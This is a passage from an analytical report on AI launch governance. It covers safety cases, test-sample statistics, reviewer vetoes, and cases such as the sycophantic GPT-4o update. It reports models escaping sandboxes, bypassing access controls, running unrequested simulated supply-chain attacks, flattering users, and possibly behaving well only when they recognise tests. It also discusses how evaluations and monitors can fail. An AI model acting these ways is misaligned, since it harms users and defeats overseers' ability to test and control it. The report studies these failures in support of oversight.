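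The next premise is that launching too early does more harm than waiting unnecessarily. A launch that should have waited can kill people or put dangerous model weights on the internet permanently, while an unnecessary wait wastes some time. Launching Challenger killed seven people, when the alternative was to wait for a warmer day. The difference is not always so clear. Holding back a model that catches doctors' mistakes harms patients for as long as the delay lasts, and a developer can reverse a bad update to a hosted chatbot fairly quickly. So this premise supports a heavy burden of proof where the harm would be severe or permanent, and a lighter one elsewhere.

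The next reason is that the developer is best placed to find out whether a system is dangerous. It has the model, the logs and the staff, and decides how much testing to pay for. If objectors have to show danger, a developer that tests less leaves them less evidence, so it gains by not looking. This applies to small launches as well as large ones. It is probably the best of the four reasons, because it holds even when nobody knows how the harms of launching and halting compare.

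The last premise is about fairness. The developer earns revenue from the launch, while some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, so the developer owes them a justification. Newman and colleagues make the related point that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". A developer can reply that outsiders also share the benefits, which is a fair answer to its users but a poor one to someone whose network a criminal breaks into with the model's help.

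If these premises hold, a launch should wait when the evidence is inconclusive, and it should need more evidence when the possible harm is greater. OpenAI already uses a small version of this rule in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has shown that the alert is real.

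The obvious objection to requiring launchers to prove safety is that nothing would ever launch, because no one can prove an AI system safe. Anthropic concedes that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI before he resigned, warned that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A former White House staff member raised a similar worry in June 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the US government had in effect begun to require its approval for frontier releases without knowing what a developer would have to show, so it would refuse every request until it had a standard.

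But he is objecting to the lack of a standard, and supplying one answers most of his objection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe *enough*, meaning that they don't pose an unacceptable risk. A developer can show that a failure rate is below a stated limit without showing that it is zero, much as engineers approving a bridge show that it will carry a stated load. If a developer sets its own limit, though, it can choose one it already meets, and the launcher would then bear the burden of proof in name only.

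### How to build a safety case

A safety case starts with a precise claim about "a given application in a given environment". Anthropic takes this wording from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that edits customers' software. The developer might claim that the agent will take a seriously harmful action nobody asked for in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions when customers run it with its standard permissions and monitoring. This claim specifies the system, the conditions of use, the harm and the limit. It doesn't cover customers who give the agent wider permissions, so the developer would need a new safety case for that use.

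The developer next breaks its claim into smaller ones that it can support with evidence. It might argue that the agent attempts such an action in 1 session in 100, that the permissions block nine attempts in ten, and that monitoring catches nine in ten of the rest before they do damage. The agent would then do damage in 1 session in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10). The developer would support the first estimate with tests of the agent's behaviour, and the other two with exercises in which a team tries to defeat each safeguard.

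Finally, the developer has to defend the steps that connect the evidence to the claim, and reviewers should examine these steps most closely. The multiplication assumes that monitoring works as well on attempts that got past the permissions as on attempts in general. But those may be the cleverest attempts, and so the hardest to catch. If monitoring catches only half of them, the rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, even though every test result was accurate. In a good case, the developer states assumptions like this one openly and describes what would show them to be false.

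For example, Apollo is checking four claims at OpenAI, according to thezvi: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the others, because a clean record in tests and internal use means less if a model can plan subversion without leaving traces in its reasoning.

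Anthropic estimates that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. Even at that length, its main weakness is that the people who write it want the project to go ahead and can only address dangers they think of. thezvi worries about this habit of listing risks and dealing with each in turn.

OpenAI tried to address some of these problems in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for training runs, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would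 struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The documentation covers training, containment and monitoring. For training, developers should find and fix tasks with loopholes, so that a model doesn't earn high scores by cheating. For containment, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should have models try to break out of the sandbox and should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, so they can reconstruct an incident.

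Once a team has written its safety case, someone else looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. This partly offsets the team's wish to proceed. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can block the run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* also describes two conditions that stop a run after it has begun. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. Under the second condition, approval lasts only while the safety case holds, which is true of few release gates.

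These guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI was still putting them into effect when it published them. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said that these and other new requirements slowed its releases.

### How many clean tests are enough

The agent's developer promised fewer than 1 harmful action in 10,000 sessions. Suppose it has no data on the separate safeguards and tests the whole system by running the agent many times under realistic conditions. If it sees no failures, how many runs does it need to support its promise?

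If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so the developer can find the rate at which its clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, but the developer can't claim that from these tests.

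The developer needs about 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. If one run fails, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total. The table shows how the numbers grow and what each rate would mean for a service with 10 million sessions a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10,000 |
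| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 1 |

So a developer could pass 30,000 tests without one failure and still have 1,000 failures on the first day. A thousand clumsy summaries a day might be an acceptable nuisance, but deleting a thousand databases would be a disaster, so a limit has to specify the harm as well as the rate.

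Many safety tests are far smaller than this, especially those in which an agent works for a long time on each task. In the exercise behind a July 2026 incident report, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, or about 17 per model. That can be enough for comparing test environments, which was the purpose, but a model that behaved perfectly in all 17 runs could still have had a true failure rate as high as 16%. Small tests can also miss behaviour that isn't especially rare. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable. Someone who tested a model with that tendency 50 times would have a 47% chance of never seeing it.

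Trials accumulate much faster in real use. A service with 10 million sessions a day gets through 30,000 in less than five minutes. Launching first and measuring afterwards may well be sensible when failures are minor and reversible, but when they are severe, the public suffers harm while the developer is still measuring the risk. Robinson objected to OpenAI's reliance on this method, arguing that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the time for trial and error was over.

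No developer can run 30 million realistic tests of whether an agent will cause a catastrophe, so a safety case for the worst harms can't rest on the number of tests passed. It needs other arguments, for example that the model lacks a necessary ability or can't reach the systems it would need.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* rule assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. Tests never fully meet these assumptions, because testers reuse similar tasks and customers do things no tester imagined. A model that can recognise a test creates a worse problem, because it may behave well only when it detects one.

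Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in all of those. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials contain any information about how it treats real customers. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 1,000 possible failures a day to 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials put no limit on its failure rate in real use, however many the developer runs. The developer may not know how many tests the model recognised, in which case it can't correct the bound.

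A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. To check, a developer could give it several versions of the same task, some of which look more artificial than others, and see whether the failure rate changes. If it doesn't, the ordinary test results deserve more trust. A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that takes a simulation for a game might do things in it that it would avoid on a real system.

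OpenAI's guidelines treat a model's ability to recognise tests as possible grounds for a halt. According to the Indian Express, they say developers should track how often models recognise tests and set specific levels at which this blocks further progress. Developers should also keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If a grader penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out without changing its behaviour. The developer then loses one of its best ways to discover that the model had noticed the test.

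If a model often recognizes that it is being tested, its developer has less evidence of safety than it thought, though this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. It is a reason to wait if whoever is launching the model must show that it is safe, but not if objectors must prove that it is dangerous.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with its users. The model endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI is unusually frank about what it knew before the launch.

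OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The combined update did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. However, some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and they weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but the launch process included no test for it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.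 OpenAI used tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress.

OpenAI considered holding back an update with good metrics because of subjective remarks from a few testers, but decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

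The good numbers should have counted for less. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model will do well in a test of whether users like it. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were among the things the A/B test measured. The test therefore had little chance of revealing sycophancy and may have rewarded it. The testers' impressions were vaguer but came from a different source, so they were more informative about this fault.

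Still, a tester's unease shouldn't automatically cancel a launch. The right response depends on how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. In 100 updates, they would object to six faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so an objection would mean a 25% chance of a serious fault. That would easily justify spending a week finding out what the testers noticed, but not abandoning the update.

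OpenAI should have briefly held the launch in response to the testers' unease. It could have asked them for examples, had its researchers turn those into a rough test for sycophancy, and compared the new model with the old one. The update wasn't urgent, and the delay would have done little harm. If the test had shown no increase in sycophancy, OpenAI could have launched with better evidence than before.

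Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only imperfect measures or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add a sycophancy test, and concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The new rule moves the burden of proof towards the launcher, since someone now has to approve a model's behaviour explicitly. But the rule has no threshold for how strong an impression must be, so people with a deadline could still dismiss one as too weak.

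### Astra's unrequested attacks

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra was much more precise. On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which a pre-release version of the model had a chance to attack targets outside its task. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

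The gap in completed attacks is probably not due to chance. Even if AISI had run each model only 48 times, making the percentages equivalent to 14 attacks and three, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. The cause is less clear. Astra may have been more willing to attack, or the two models may have been equally willing and Sol, which is much worse at hacking, failed more often. Counting attempts as well as successes would distinguish these explanations. If Astra was more willing to attack, that would point to a fault in training, but if willingness hadn't changed, OpenAI would need stronger containment.

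Other evidence favoured Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a different simulation, with 54,218 tasks, in which monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In some of the flagged cases, Astra had bypassed a safeguard or an access control. The newer model did better in this simulation and much worse in AISI's attack scenario, which is possible because a model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous in a particular kind of situation. Even Astra's lower rate, about one flag in 1,600 tasks, would come to more than 6,000 flags a day in a service with 10 million sessions a day, if real use resembled the simulation.

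OpenAI could reasonably point out that AISI tested Astra without the classifiers that most customers would have, so the 29.2% doesn't estimate how often the released product would attack someone. But it does show how much the product's safety depends on those classifiers, and it is unclear whether they would catch an attack that the model starts by itself rather than one that a user requests. The figure is more relevant to people who use the model with fewer restrictions, such as OpenAI's own staff or the testers who received its full hacking ability.

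OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI published its report. Socket was discussing the test in early September, so at least some findings were known by then, and OpenAI may well have had them before the launch. The result didn't cross any written limit in OpenAI's framework, so the launch wasn't an override.

OpenAI should nevertheless have had to explain why the release was safe, because an outside evaluator had found a regression this large on a severe kind of harm. The most useful step would have been to repeat the runs with the classifiers and monitoring on, and to check whether Astra had recognised that it was in a simulation. Until those results were in, OpenAI had good reason to withhold the uses most like the test, in which Astra works unattended and can reach systems outside its task. The regression was a weaker reason to delay uses in which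 Astra only answers questions and has no tools it could use in an attack.

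## Who can say no inside an AI company

OpenAI would have had to explain Astra's unrequested attacks before releasing the model only if someone could delay the release. Most AI companies have committees or officers who seem to have that job, but their powers vary widely.

Someone with the power to advise gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. Someone with the power to approve must consent before a launch can go ahead. Someone with a veto can block a launch that other people want. If the holder does nothing, a launch that needs approval waits, while a launch that is only open to a veto goes ahead. Someone with the power to reverse can undo a decision that has already taken effect, for instance through a rollback. Someone with the power to halt can interrupt work immediately, usually for a short time, before anyone has worked out who is right.

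How effective these powers are depends on who appoints the people who hold them, who can remove those people, and what information they receive. A chief executive who can drop a reviewer next year has some influence over what the reviewer says this year, even if neither mentions it, and a board can't veto a launch that it learns about only after it has happened.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including the go/no-go decision and whether to accept any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

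The ban on filibustering has a sensible purpose, since an advisory group without a deadline could block any launch by asking for one more test. But the rule is broader than that purpose requires. It lets leadership go ahead without the SAG at any time, not only after the SAG has missed a deadline.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI wants this rotation to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experience. But a member who opposes a launch may later need the chief executive's goodwill to keep their seat, and if the group is split, the chair whom the chief executive picked breaks the tie.

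The SAG has more information than anyone else involved, because it may get opinions from independent experts in addition to the reports and deep dives already described. Yet it can only advise on a launch. It also only makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework, and leadership decides. The person who accepts the risk can therefore also change the rules for accepting it, unless the board objects.

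Under Appendix B, OpenAI's board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from leadership. Nobody can recall published weights, so the board would have to act before an open-weight launch, but OpenAI's rules don't require leadership to wait for the board.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, oversight of systemic risk there. The framework refers readers to Appendix B for details of who governs deployment, so it doesn't seem to create a separate veto. It does require OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. A director who wanted to object could at least check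 whether any of those conditions had occurred.

### The committee that can delay a release

OpenAI described a stronger power in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), where it wrote that the SSC oversees major releases and "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Two months later, in Appendix B, OpenAI gave the board the power to reverse decisions and left out the committee's power to delay.

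The committee's power to delay a release amounts to a veto only if the committee also decides when the concerns are resolved, because it can then keep a model off the market for as long as it likes. If management decides, the committee can only force a pause and a second discussion. OpenAI's published wording leaves unclear who decides.

The committee is more independent than it was at first. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, its members included Altman, the chief executive, and senior staff such as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The staff would have been judging models they had helped to build. Altman left in September 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists the new committee's main members as Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony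 executive. Staff members can also leave or change jobs. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, published in April 2025, only two of the five staff members it names from the original committee still had similar jobs at OpenAI.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so its members don't work for the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board can in principle remove him, and did in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. Directors presumably remember this when they consider blocking a major launch.

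The committee's information comes largely from the people it oversees. OpenAI said in its *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a reasoning model it released in 2024. The committee would keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring. It would also meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams. These meetings give it a source of information besides the chief executive, although OpenAI didn't say who chooses the representatives.

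No public record appears to show the committee delaying a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, but accounts of that decision suggest it came from staff and management. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, and Altman described it on television as part of the normal course of business. Neither *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) nor *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) mentions the committee.

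The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's committee is effective. The committee may have agreed with every launch so far, or asked for delays in private. Management may also drop weak candidates because it expects the committee to object, in which case the committee's power has an effect even if it is never used. But the public record would look the same if the committee had never looked closely. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed and delayed each year.

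### Halting work on the spot

People lower in the company can call a halt fastest. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Up to an hour may therefore pass before a halt, even when everyone follows the rules. In August 2026 the requirement covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

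It makes sense to give the power to pause work to people who could never approve a launch. They see the problem first, and a mistaken pause usually wastes only some computing time. But the pause is supposed to be short, and the decision about restarting belongs to others. A duty engineer could not have sustained OpenAI's 11-day pause alone. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September.

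The rule also applies to what a model does, such as breaking out of its sandbox. But an engineer who thinks the safety case is weak can't use the rule to stop a launch.

The table shows how the five powers are spread at OpenAI.

| Power | Holder | Who chooses the holder | What the holder sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designate, for one-year terms | Test results, safeguards reports and any extra studies it requests |
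| Approve | The chief executive or a designate | The board chooses the chief executive, who chooses the designate | The SAG's recommendation and the evidence behind it |
| Veto | No one under Appendix B, but OpenAI says the SSC can delay releases | SSC members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Regular reports, and meetings with safety and security staff |
| Reverse | The board | Directors don't work for the chief executive | Periodic briefings and whatever the SSC requests |
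| Halt on the spot | Safety, security and research teams | Management | Monitoring alerts |

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic gives more power to a body outside management. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors and choose their own successors. Anthropic expanded the Trust's powers in April with version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the Trust regularly. These powers mostly concern what the Trust gets to see, which is a good place to start, since the company could otherwise choose lenient reviewers.

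The Trust can also withhold approval when Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, that is, on what rivals have already released. GovAI explains that both the board and the Trust must approve such a decision. This provides an outside check where competition is most likely to distort judgement. However, the company decides whether marginal risk was part of its reasoning, and the policy doesn't appear to give the Trust a veto over ordinary launches.

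Anthropic also recommends limits on chief executives across the industry. It thinks that once AI systems can do the work of top research teams, developers will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on how staff use models internally. It says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

The other three companies' frameworks, as published in 2025, keep the decision with management. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level becomes generally available. Microsoft leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. It also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. At Meta, a leadership team approves a release, asks for more testing or requires further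 safeguards. None of the three frameworks appears to give a veto to anyone who doesn't answer to management.

### How published frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

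Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes decision-making, advice and challenge, audit and board oversight, was 20%. A company that matched the best performer on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, and that gap was the widest in the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, the low governance scores are hard to blame on immature science.

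The companies scored especially poorly on independent oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere got 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, because companies qualify important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider".

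These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company can do more or less than it promises, and the scoring required some subjective judgement. OpenAI, for instance, has a head of preparedness, whose job is to anticipate severe risks, but it is not among the four companies that scored above zero for a risk officer. A high score is also weak evidence of veto power, because a risk officer may have a detailed job description but no power to block anything. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned its 34%.

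### One reviewer or two

Adding a second person who can say no helps stop bad launches, but it also stops some good ones. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) by comparing organisations in which several people must approve a project with organisations in which any one of them can approve it alone.

Suppose two reviewers judge launches independently, and each approves a dangerous launch with probability 0.2 and a sound one with probability 0.9. If both must approve, a dangerous launch goes ahead with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a sound one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If one approval is enough, a launch is blocked only when both reject it, so a dangerous launch goes ahead with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and a sound one with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

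Few companies would deliberately let either of two executives approve a launch alone, but that is the rule in practice whenever a team refused by one can take the same model to the other.

Whether a second reviewer is worth having depends on how common dangerous launches are and how much harm they do. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed launches are dangerous. A single reviewer lets through 2 of those and blocks 9 of the 90 sound ones. Requiring approval from both reviewers cuts the dangerous launches that get through to 0.4 on average, but blocks about 17 sound ones. The company therefore loses about five more sound launches for each additional dangerous one it prevents. That trade is worthwhile if the danger is a biological weapon, but not if it is an awkward tone of voice. If only 1 launch in 100 is dangerous, the company loses about 56 sound launches for each additional dangerous one it prevents.

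All this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which they rarely do. They read the same report, face the same deadline and may owe their jobs to the same person. If a danger is missing from the report, both will probably miss it. If each reviewer has a chance *p* of passing a launch, and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both pass it is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The table includes a correlation of 0.5.

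| Rule | Dangerous launch gets through | Sound launch gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Both must agree, independent | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Both must agree, correlation 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Either may launch, independent | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Either may launch, correlation 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

As the correlation rises, the results of both two-person rules move closer to the result for one reviewer. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer always repeats the first one's verdict and has no effect. If the correlation is the same for dangerous and sound launches, the second reviewer's benefits and drawbacks shrink in proportion, so the trade-off stays at about five sound launches for each dangerous one.

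However, how often reviewers agree may well differ between dangerous and sound launches. They could share a blind spot about a real danger and still disagree at random about harmless details. In the worst case, they always agree about dangerous launches and judge sound ones independently. The probability of approving a dangerous launch then stays at 0.20, the same as with one reviewer, while the probability of approving a sound one falls to 0.81, so the company pays for a second reviewer who adds no safety. Two reviewers with different information, such as one who studies the tests and another who watches how staff use the model, are more useful than two experts with the same report.

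In the same model, the power to block a launch adds little protection if whoever holds it rarely reviews launches. Suppose the chief executive approves launches and a board committee can block them, but the committee looks closely at only one launch in four and lets the rest pass. If their judgements are independent and each wrongly clears a dangerous launch they review with probability 0.2, a dangerous launch gets through with probability 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.16. That probability would be 0.20 without the committee and 0.04 if the committee looked closely at every launch.

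### A veto the chief executive doesn't control

At OpenAI, the chief executive accepts the residual risk of a launch and is also responsible for revenue, for keeping up with competitors and for the careers of most of the people who advise him on that risk. Even if he is sincere, he may find the reassuring evidence more persuasive. Advisers can't correct for this if he is free to reject their advice, and OpenAI's rules don't require it to announce that leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group. The main argument for an independent veto is that a launch with severe and irreversible risks should need approval from at least one person who gains nothing from it.

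In July 2026, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, that Jain would replace him for the time being, and that the department would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. He may be right, since an engineer who is involved early can prevent a problem that a late veto could only respond to. But someone responsible for both research and safety has to weigh one against the other. The company still needs a person who doesn't have to make that tradeoff, and the safety department can't easily provide one.

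One objection to a veto is that it changes who gets appointed. A chief executive can tolerate a blunt adviser because he can overrule them. If the adviser has a veto, the chief executive may choose someone more agreeable. In the two-reviewer model, suppose the agreeable veto-holder passes 60% of dangerous launches. If the chief executive still passes 20%, the two together let through 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, which is better than the 20% before the veto. But if he relied on the blunt adviser and passes 40% without that advice, the two together let through 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, which is worse than before.

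The usual reply is to stop the chief executive from appointing the veto-holder. The board could make the appointment instead, for a fixed term of several years, and allow removal only for stated reasons. The problem then shifts to whoever chooses the board, but directors usually have less of their careers invested in one launch. A company could also keep its blunt advisory group and give the veto to a different body, which would avoid most of the damage in the example.

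A veto might also blur accountability. Responsibility is clear when one person decides, but when two must agree, each may check less carefully because the other is also checking, and each can blame the other after a disaster. If relying on a colleague leads each reviewer to pass more than about 45% of dangerous launches, the two together do worse than one careful reviewer who passes 20%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is just over 0.20.

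The best solution is to have the veto-holder and the chief executive answer different questions. The veto-holder would judge only whether the residual risk of severe harm is below a stated limit, and would give a written reason either way. The chief executive would remain responsible for the launch as a whole and couldn't use the absence of a veto as an excuse. This works better when the limit is precise, but most current frameworks don't set a precise limit. Without one, the veto-holder would partly be deciding how much risk is acceptable, so the two roles would still overlap somewhat.

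The third objection is that vetoes slow urgent fixes. A company that discovers on a Saturday night that its filters can be bypassed shouldn't have to convene a committee before fixing them. OpenAI began to correct the sycophantic GPT-4o late on a Sunday, and waiting for more approvals would have exposed more users to it.

Most urgent fixes reduce what a model can do or who can use it, and a veto doesn't need to cover those. Anyone on duty could tighten a filter or roll a model back, but extending access would still need the veto-holder's consent. A new version that fixes one fault but might introduce another is harder to handle. The company could release it at once, then withdraw it after a few days unless the veto-holder agrees to keep it. Appendix B already lets OpenAI ask the SAG for an urgent review of a severe and rapidly developing risk, so the company evidently thinks quick review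 is possible.

OpenAI worries about filibustering, and a veto-holder who could delay a launch indefinitely without giving reasons would have too much power. A deadline helps, but the rule for what happens when it passes matters more. If the launch then goes ahead automatically, management can get it through by keeping the veto-holder busy or short of information. Sending undecided cases to the full board instead would put pressure on both sides to finish the review on time.

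The case for an independent veto looks good for launches that could contribute to severe and irreversible harm, including any open-weight release of a highly capable model. It is much weaker for routine updates, where stopping one bad launch would not justify losing five others. At OpenAI, the SSC comes closest to being a suitable body to hold the veto. It would need to see every launch that could contribute to such harm beforehand, have some technical staff of its own, and make clear that it decides when its concerns are resolved.

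### What ordinary staff can do

Most people who notice a problem have none of the five powers, except perhaps the power to pause a misbehaving system. They can still raise a concern, refuse to take part, resign or tell someone outside the company.

Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take corrective action if it confirms the report. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can hardly complain that leadership ignored the SAG without knowing what it recommended. But asking for a summary reveals their interest, which may deter some employees.

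Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes three channels: an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy with more channels, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful for the many people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

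Neither company gives staff a formal right to a particular outcome, but their concerns can be enough to stop a release. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had no published veto, yet their findings led OpenAI to drop the release. It helped that the findings were specific (the model did worse than its predecessor on measured tests) and that Jain and the rest of management accepted them. The result might have been different if management had disagreed.

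Refusing to take part works best when the work needs rare skills or when many people refuse together. If only one engineer refuses to prepare a release, a colleague will probably do it instead. The engineer may also lose her job, because American employers can dismiss most staff without giving a reason.

Resigning makes a concern public and harder to ignore. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and CBS News included the warning in its report on GPT-6.1 Astra. But resignation also leaves the company with one fewer sceptic. If the most worried people keep leaving, the people who review the next model will be less worried on average, and their judgements will be more alike.

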